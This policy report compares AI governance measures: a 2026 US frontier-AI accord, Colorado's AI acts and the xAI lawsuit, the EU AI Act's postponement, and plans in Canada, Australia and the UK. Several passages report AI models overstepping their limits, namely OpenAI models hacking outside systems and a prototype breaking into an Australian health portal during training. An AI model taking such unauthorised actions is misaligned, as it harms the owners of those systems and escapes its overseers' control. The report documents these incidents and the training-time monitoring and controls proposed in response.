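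A broken promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised safety audits it had never carried out might be deceiving them. However, Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

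### The accord compared with the 2023 commitments

| Commitment of 2023 | Counterpart in the accord |
|---|---|
| Red-team models before release, with outside experts | Monitor models in training and deployment; an outsider assesses the controls |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | Companies meet regularly to set standards; none of the four steps involves telling the government |
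| Protect model weights from hackers and insiders | None of the four steps names this |
| Encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities | None |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | None |
| Publish reports on capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Reports go to the board; none of the steps requires publication |
| Research bias, discrimination and privacy | None |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | None |
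| No equivalent | An internal team to check the controls |
| No equivalent | An independent board committee |
| No equivalent | Controls to stop models from hacking into other systems |

The accord covers a much narrower range of subjects than the 2023 commitments. It omits fairness, although three of the 2023 commitments referred to bias. It also drops transparency to the public, and directors and auditors now receive the information instead. It keeps robustness and security against dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, and covers them in more detail than before. The 2025 Action Plan had already shifted the emphasis in the same way.

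The accord is better than the 2023 list in two respects. It covers training as well as release, so it applies to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which a promise to test models before release would not have prevented. It also assigns responsibility to specific people inside the company. This is more definite than the 2023 promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, which nobody could define exactly, because a board either has an independent committee on AI safety or does not.

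The accord therefore meets the first recommendation of Wang and colleagues, that commitments be precise, fairly well, at least about organisation. It doesn't state how dangerous a capability must be before a company has to act. It partly meets their second recommendation, that commitments suit the signatories. Most of the six are leading developers, but Nvidia mainly makes chips, though it also trains models. The accord falls short on their third recommendation, because accounts of its text mention no deadline and no duty to publish what the auditors find.

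Of the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, but xAI had not. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and scored above average in the 2025 study, but they are not among the six, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

The administration's first argument is competition. Trump described AI as a race with China in which there would be no second place, and said hours before the accord appeared that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. He also argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect. That is difficult to reconcile with the accord's provision for outside auditors, unless private evaluators can understand a model when government inspectors cannot. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which suggests that government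 testers can be useful too.

Johnson called the accord a "statement of principles" that sets expectations. He preferred it to a law because AI had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete and agreement in Congress was "elusive". Companies can revise their controls as soon as a new danger appears, whereas Congress might need years to amend a statute. Still, the accord's signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations".

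Supporters interpreted this openness differently. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's remark that the pact was only a start. Zuckerberg also used the word "start". Amodei, who had been among the most prominent advocates of slowing down, added that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. His signature shows that he thought the four steps were worth taking, but it is hardly evidence that he thought they were enough.

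Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies also need to make their models safer.

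His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions. A company that delays a model to fix a safety problem bears the whole loss from the delay, while much of the harm from an accident falls on other people. A board committee doesn't change these incentives, because directors also answer to investors who want the company to win.

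On the day of the signing, The New York Times gave the critics an example when it reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's board already had a safety and security committee, which dated from 2024, but the reports don't make clear whether the warnings reached it. If they did, having a committee was not enough; if they didn't, the second and fourth layers of the accord might have helped by giving the staff who raised the warnings a route to the directors.

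Supporters can answer that companies still face ordinary law. After the Hugging Face break-in, a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI in California under the state's computer-crime law. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and acknowledged it was unclear which laws might apply. This uncertainty may make companies careful, but it also means victims cannot count on compensation.

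### What companies had done by December

NPR noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to, before they signed it. Deutscher found that the leading developers already had internal controls, though these had not always worked. A company can therefore truthfully claim to have carried out part of the accord even if it has changed nothing.

In early December 2026 there was still little public evidence of what the six companies had done because of the pledge. Two months is a short time to hire an auditor and complete a serious audit, so the lack of results was not yet a sign of bad faith. The board committees should be the easiest part to verify, because Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded and publish the charters of their main board committees. The audits will be much harder for outsiders to judge unless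 the companies choose to release them.

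## Principles written into statute: Colorado and the European Union

Only a legislature can repeal a statute, whereas a company can drop a pledge and a president can revoke an executive order alone. In May 2024 Colorado enacted the first broad American law on private companies' use of AI, and in June the European Union adopted its AI Act. Both laws turned parts of the trustworthy-AI documents into legal duties. By August 2026 Colorado had replaced its act before anyone had to comply with it, and the EU had postponed most of the duties that came from its 2019 guidelines.

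### The duties in Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (SB 24-205, 2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. OMB sets a higher threshold for federal agencies' AI, which counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision.

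Developers and deployers (the companies that use a system) had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Like the Blueprint's definition, this covered unintended harm. But because the act included the word "unlawful", existing discrimination law determined which unequal results counted, and the legislature didn't have to choose a measure of fairness.

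Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law. A court asks whether a company took the precautions a careful company would take, so an employer could have complied even if its software later turned out to discriminate. The act listed the main precautions, and a court would presume that a company that followed them had taken reasonable care unless the state's attorney general proved otherwise.

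The developer of the hiring tool that passed fewer women than men would have had to give the employer a summary of the training data and explain how it had tested the tool for discrimination. If it later found that the tool had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known customer. The employer would have had to assess the tool's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial change, and tell applicants about the tool before making a decision. A woman it rejected would have been told the main reasons, how much the tool had contributed and where its data came from. She could have corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human reviewer if that was technically feasible. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could have skipped the impact assessments if they did not train the tool on their own data.

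Colorado's act gave NIST's voluntary framework legal weight in two ways. First, a deployer needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the framework's "latest version", the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or something equivalent. Second, a company that had broken the act could defend itself if it had found the violation through testing, feedback or internal review, had fixed it, and otherwise followed one of these standards. Following NIST's framework was not a defence on its own. Because the act referred to the latest version, the revision the White House ordered in 2025 could have changed part of Colorado's standard.

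Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the rejected applicant could not have sued under it. She would still have received information that could help her sue under older discrimination laws.

### How Colorado replaced the act

Governor Jared Polis signed the act reluctantly. In a letter to legislators, quoted in CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*, he worried about the effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements" in the state. He urged them to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect on February 1, 2026, the National Law Review reported.

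Colorado legislators tried and failed to revise the state's AI law during the regular session of 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In a special session that August, they still could not agree on the content, so they only moved the start date to June 30, 2026. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and companies that feared the cost. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado.

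One dispute was over who should be liable when a tool discriminates. In March 2026 Polis released a proposal that would make the developer liable if a customer used the tool as designed, and the customer liable if it modified the tool or used it in a way the developer had not intended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's draft bill from the same month, *Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), would have repealed the act and re-enacted it in a different form.

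On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims concerning free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. The department had never intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

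The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Title VII also covers disparate impact, so a judge who accepted the first argument would cast doubt on much of American employment law.

The second argument was narrower and probably stronger. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A statute that treats some racial discrimination more leniently than other racial discrimination is open to constitutional challenge, though Colorado could have replied that the exemption applied only to the new act and that employers who discriminated this way would still be liable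 under older laws. The legislature could also have deleted the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

No court ruled on either argument. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused the case at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the order stops the state from investigating any violation that occurs before the court decides on an injunction or within 14 days after that decision. xAI has to request the injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules for the act or for "any legislation that may replace or amend" it (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026).

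Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, less than seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to start.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences such a decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
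| Notice before a decision | Purpose of the system, nature of the decision, a description and contact details | A short notice, which can be a prominent public one |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of its data | A plain-language description, including the system's role |
| Correction of data | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
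| Start | February 1, 2026, then June 30, 2026; never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

The legislature kept weaker transparency requirements and removed most of the act's fairness provisions. The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, which the law firm Davis Polk counts among the most controversial parts of the old one. Companies in Colorado have also lost one of their main legal reasons to follow NIST's framework.

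If the hiring tool rejects a woman in 2027, she will learn that it played a part and can have a wrong employment date corrected, but not her score. The new act no longer requires the employer to check whether the tool passes fewer women than men, though older discrimination laws still give employers and developers some reason to do so. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the act also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of such technology. The new act is broader than the old in that it applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

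Squire Patton Boggs (2026), another law firm, attributes the effort to replace the act partly to federal pressure. The dates suggest the pressure was at most a contributing cause. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and the working group had finished its draft before xAI sued. However, the draft came three months after Trump singled out Colorado's act in an executive order. The lawsuit may also have made supporters of the 2024 act more willing to compromise, since they risked losing all of it in court.

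The new act may not start smoothly either. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, and published drafts in August and October. In a letter with the October draft, his office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. If the state adopts its rules on December 31, xAI will have until January 28 to seek its injunction. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that xAI's challenge could delay the new act as well.

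### Federal pressure on state AI laws

Congress considered blocking state AI laws a year before xAI sued. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Trump then used his own powers. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

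- The attorney general was to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to some of the money in a federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to identify these laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal consumer-protection law overrides state AI laws.
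- White House advisers were to draft a proposal for Congress.

None of these measures cancels a state law. The Constitution places federal statutes above state laws, but an executive order is not a statute, and Congress has given the president no power to displace state AI laws. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress also controls the conditions on federal grants, so a state that loses money can ask a court to decide whether the law behind the grant allows the new condition. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has since made the same point about the president's powers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

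The administration's main argument is that companies cannot innovate quickly if they must follow 50 sets of rules. The rules that take effect in Colorado and California on January 1, 2027 partly support this. Suppose a manager reads a hiring tool's score, weighs it against the rest of the application and has the authority to ignore it. Zweifel-Keegan's comparison implies that California's rules would not cover the tool, because a human makes the decision, but that Colorado's act would if the score materially influenced the result. An employer in both states needs legal advice on each definition.

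Supporters of state laws reply that states are acting because Congress has not. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025. A single national standard would address the companies' complaint, but the administration's order threatened state laws before one existed.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. An agency can preempt state law through regulations that Congress has authorised it to write, but a policy statement only sets out the agency's view. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal named.

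A court did rule on a different state law that summer. On July 27, xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on software that creates fake nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its enactment to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company appealed. The decision did not depend on whether the ban was constitutional, so it offers little indication of how courts will treat laws on discrimination.

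A milder form of preemption remained possible in Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

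Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for companies that use AI, so most of Colorado's new act could probably stand. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Someone would then have to decide what "more protective" means when one state requires audits and another requires disclosure.

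Congress had not passed a preemption statute by the end of November. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard without ending the differences between states.

### The EU guidelines as articles of law

The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites the seven requirements that the Commission's expert group published in 2019. Most of the Act's corresponding duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, lending, policing, migration and public benefits.

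| Requirement of 2019 | Main articles | What a regulator can check | What remains open or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | Whether a competent person can interpret, override and stop the system | Whether that person uses the power well |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Risk records, stated accuracy, backup plans, protection against attack | What error rate is acceptable |
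| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Where the training data came from and whether they represent the people affected | Privacy, which is mostly left to data-protection law |
| Transparency | 12, 13, 50, 86 | Logs, instructions, notices that people are dealing with AI, explanations of decisions | How detailed an explanation must be |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 27 | Records of a search for bias; assessments of effects on fundamental rights | Which measure of fairness to use; diverse teams |
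| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Very little for high-risk systems | Nearly all of it, through voluntary codes |
| Accountability | 11, 17, 43, 99 | Technical documents, quality management, conformity assessments | How thorough a company's assessment of its own system must be |

Under the EU's AI Act, an official could have tested much more about Amsterdam's welfare model. The model would probably count as high-risk, because the act's list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, so a regulator could have asked why the city's data contained far too many suspicious cases. Article 15 would have required the developer to state the model's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. If the city had refused a benefit on the basis of the model's output, Article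 86 would have entitled the applicant to an explanation of the model's role.

The act would not have settled which of the four fairness measures the city should choose. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. A regulator can easily check whether a developer did this examination, but the act sets no limit on the gap that may remain. It also requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Legislators expected European standards bodies to supply the technical detail. They gave companies that follow the official standards a presumption of compliance, much as Colorado did for companies that followed its list of precautions.

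The legislators also went further than the guidelines by reviving some of the "red lines" that the expert group had left out. Article 5 prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm, and restricts police use of facial recognition to identify people in public. Article 50 requires chatbots to be recognisable as AI. The act does not cover autonomous weapons, another of those red lines, because it excludes military systems. Companies that violate the Article 5 prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

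### The digital omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions had different start dates. The prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing this timetable in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The AI part aimed to reduce the regulatory burden and address what the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls acknowledged implementation challenges. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, chose fixed dates instead.

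| Duty | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Already in force; the omnibus added new prohibitions |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Already in force |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

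The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the signature to 8 July and the publication to 24 July. The amendments took effect on 27 July, at what the law firm Garrigues described as the very last minute. Companies would have had to comply with the original rules for stand-alone systems six days later.

The strongest argument for the delay is that companies did not know precisely what they had to do. The technical standards were late, and the Commission had missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the guidelines were still a draft when the omnibus was published. A maker of recruitment software could therefore have faced fines in August for breaking rules whose scope the Commission had not finished explaining. European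 companies had complained about the uncertainty for some time, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

Opponents could reply that the Commission was partly responsible for the unreadiness it cited. People who apply for jobs, loans or benefits now have to wait 16 months longer for the act's protection, and companies that had prepared on time gain nothing from it. Some systems may never have to comply. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its developer later changes the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the omnibus clarified which systems benefit from this grace period. A private employer's hiring tool first sold in November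 2027 could remain exempt for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from its first day on the market.

The omnibus did more than deregulate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and made it legal to process sensitive personal data for bias detection in more cases. The second change could improve fairness. A company cannot compare how its tool treats ethnic groups unless it knows or can estimate who belongs to each, and European data-protection law severely restricts the use of such information. Privacy advocates have reason to worry about the change, because a company that collects ethnicity data to find discrimination could lose or misuse it.

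### How Colorado's reversal compares with the EU's

| | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A postponement, then a narrower replacement | A postponement, with other amendments |
| Time from proposal to law | About two months from the March 2026 drafts | Just over eight months |
| Who had to agree | Both chambers of the legislature and the governor | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
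| What applied meanwhile | Older discrimination and consumer laws, but nothing from the act | The act's prohibitions and model rules, and data-protection and equality law |
| What became of the main duties | Most will never apply | Most will apply 12 to 16 months late |

Both changes took longer than Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order, which needed only his signature. In Colorado, two months of drafting and voting followed nearly two years of argument, including a failed attempt in 2025. Because the changes required agreement, supporters of the old rules could also bargain. Consumer groups in Colorado lost the duty of care but kept notices and data correction. In Brussels, the Commission had to give up its flexible start date.

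The EU's procedure was slower partly because more institutions had to agree, which may have made a full repeal of the high-risk rules unrealistic. Colorado, as a single state, was easier to pressure because its companies could threaten to do business in other states, and the federal government could support a lawsuit against it and threaten to withhold money. A company cannot avoid the EU's AI Act by moving its headquarters, since the act also covers foreign providers that sell in the EU.

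Both legislatures changed duties that had not yet taken effect. This made the change easier, because no regulator had to abandon a case and no applicant lost a right they had already used. Companies also had a clear reason to lobby, since they could still avoid the cost of complying. The omnibus left the EU provisions already in force largely intact, though not necessarily because they were in force. Legislators had started with the prohibitions, which affect few ordinary businesses, and had left the duties that were hardest to carry out until last.

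The EU staggered the start dates in its act, which limited what a postponement could undo. When it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, regulators could still act against prohibited systems, and the Commission could supervise the developers of general-purpose models. Colorado gave nearly all the duties in its act the same start date, so when the legislature moved that date, the attorney general had nothing to enforce.

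## Planned AI laws in Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea

Colorado and the EU changed laws that their legislatures had passed. A government that has only promised a law can drop it more quietly, because it has nothing to repeal. Between 2022 and 2024, the governments of Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom each said they would make some of their AI principles binding, while South Korea's parliament worked on several bills with the same aim. At the start of 2026, only South Korea had a statute. All four countries had endorsed the OECD principles in 2019 and had also written their own.

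### Canada: the bill lapsed and the directive stayed

Canada began with rules for its own officials. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the civil service, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and required departments to follow it from April 2020. The directive covers technology that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them. Its principles include transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness. Ministers can change it without Parliament's approval, much as OMB can rewrite a memorandum.

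Before a department uses such a system, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns points for risk. The questions include how vulnerable the affected people are and how long a wrong decision would harm them. The score, as a share of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision |
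|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-lived | The software |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | Only a person |
| IV | Over 75% | Very high; permanent | Only a person, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

The immigration department, for example, rated its model for sorting visitor-visa applications from abroad at level II. The model picks out routine applications and finds that the applicants meet the eligibility criteria, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer then checks these applicants for security risks and criminal records and makes the final decision. At level II the department must have an expert review the system and must tell applicants about it, but the directive would let the software decide alone. If the model could also refuse people, a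 mistake could make someone lose a job or miss a last visit to a parent. The rating would then probably rise, and at level III an official would have to make every final decision.

A second set of questions gives points for safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system that scores 56% can therefore drop from level III to level II, and no longer require a human decision-maker, based on the department's own answers. Departments have also been slow to publish their assessments. In 2024, when they had published fewer than 20, Joanna Redden of Western University counted about 300 federal uses of AI, though many of those uses fell outside the directive.

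Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) for private companies in June 2022, as part of a bill that also contained a new privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and of "biased output", monitor the systems, publish plain descriptions of them and tell the minister about serious harm. AIDA defined bias by reference to the grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act, so its idea of fairness came from existing law, as in Colorado's act. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue.

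AIDA did not define a high-impact system. The government wanted to do that later by regulation, so that the definition could keep up with the technology, but critics objected that Parliament would be voting for duties without knowing who would have to follow them. They also objected that the bill's commissioner would be an official in the ministry that promotes the AI industry. In autumn 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named seven classes of system, including those used in hiring, and added duties for general-purpose models. A House of Commons committee was still working through the bill more than a year later.

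As a stopgap, Champagne had published a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023. Its six headings were accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness. Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer, signed it. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, refused and wrote that Canada needed builders more than referees.

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. This ended the session, and government bills that had not passed, including AIDA, died with it. Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau, won the April election for the same party and appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June Solomon said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", and he did not reintroduce AIDA.

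Carney's government published an AI strategy in June 2026 that concentrated on jobs, sovereignty and wider use of AI (Ha, 2026, *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*). The strategy contained C$2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details" (Global News, *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*). The government promised legislation, but on specific problems, including chatbot safety and surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set each customer's price (Karadeglija, 2026, *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust*).

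Two bills followed within weeks, one on privacy and one on online safety (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). The online safety bill would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). Stan expected enforcement to be the hard part (*Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots*, 2026). Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and prepare for conversations about suicide or violence. Safety advocates told Global News that more work was needed (*Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*).

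A chatbot law covers a much smaller part of the economy than AIDA would have. If an employer's hiring software passes fewer women than men, Canadian applicants still rely mainly on human-rights law, and no AI statute requires the employer to look for the gap. Federal departments remain bound by the directive. Solomon said in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on frontier models (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

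### Australia: one party proposes, shelves and plans again

A conservative coalition government published Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles in November 2019: human, societal and environmental well-being; human-centred values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability.

Labor won power in 2022, and in September 2024 its industry minister, Ed Husic, published two documents on the same day. One was a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails". They asked organisations to:

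1. make someone accountable for AI
2. manage risks
3. protect systems and check data
4. test and monitor
5. keep people in control
6. tell users about AI
7. let people challenge outcomes
8. share information along the supply chain
9. keep records
10. consult the people affected

The other document proposed making nearly the same list compulsory for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. It replaced the tenth guardrail with conformity assessments, in which a company or an outsider certifies that a system complies. Husic asked the public whether to impose these requirements by amending existing laws, by passing a framework law that would amend them together, or by writing a single AI act.

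Labor won again in May 2025 with a larger majority, but Husic lost his cabinet post because of factional politics in the party, and Tim Ayres took over. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. It recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had checked existing law for gaps, and using AI-specific rules only as a last resort. In October a government centre condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices. The government then set the mandatory version aside in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Ministers argued that existing laws on privacy, consumers and discrimination already applied to AI, and they funded an AI Safety Institute to advise regulators on gaps in those laws. Husic, now a backbencher, continued to call for a single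 AI act.

The plan's approach lasted less than a year. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory rules for data centres, though these concerned power and water, and set up an Office of AI to coordinate policy, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The government did not yet know that an OpenAI prototype had broken into a health-statistics portal during training in June. OpenAI reported the intrusion only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

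Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the effect on the portal was minor but called the delay and the unauthorised access "completely unacceptable". A rapid review made 18 recommendations. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government accepted all of them, including criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

On 10 November Albanese announced a law for frontier developers and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). Albanese called Australia a "first mover", although the EU had imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025.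 His government also expected the rules to attract investment by building trust, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). It gave no date for introducing the bill.

The 2026 plan covers a handful of developers and deals with security. It does not revive Husic's guardrails, which would have reached banks, employers and hospitals that used AI for important decisions, and given people ways to challenge the result. Australia has therefore returned to binding rules for robustness while leaving fairness to its older discrimination laws. Passing the guardrails in 2024 might not have helped with the OpenAI incident, because their transparency provisions dealt mostly with information for customers, users and people affected by a decision.

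### The United Kingdom: five principles and a bill nobody has seen

The British Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply them and did not create a new one for AI. If an employer's hiring tool rejected too many women, the equality commission could act under the Equality Act, and the data-protection regulator could ask how the employer had used applicants' data. The government argued that the regulators knew their own fields, and that a rigid law would quickly become outdated and deter innovators.

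The white paper also mentioned a possible law requiring regulators to take account of the five principles, but in February 2024 the government decided to wait. Under the white paper's design, no single regulator was responsible for developers of general-purpose models, because they sell to every sector.

Labour promised to fill that gap in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, which called for binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, the new government used the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, to promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". BusinessCloud noted that this fell short of announcing a bill. In late 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute independence from his department. The institute,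 which the Conservatives had founded in November 2023, tests frontier models but cannot compel a company to hand one over.

In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Within a week, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States removed "safety" from the name of its own institute four months later. Fairness remained one of Britain's five principles, but the government's main body of technical experts would no longer study it.

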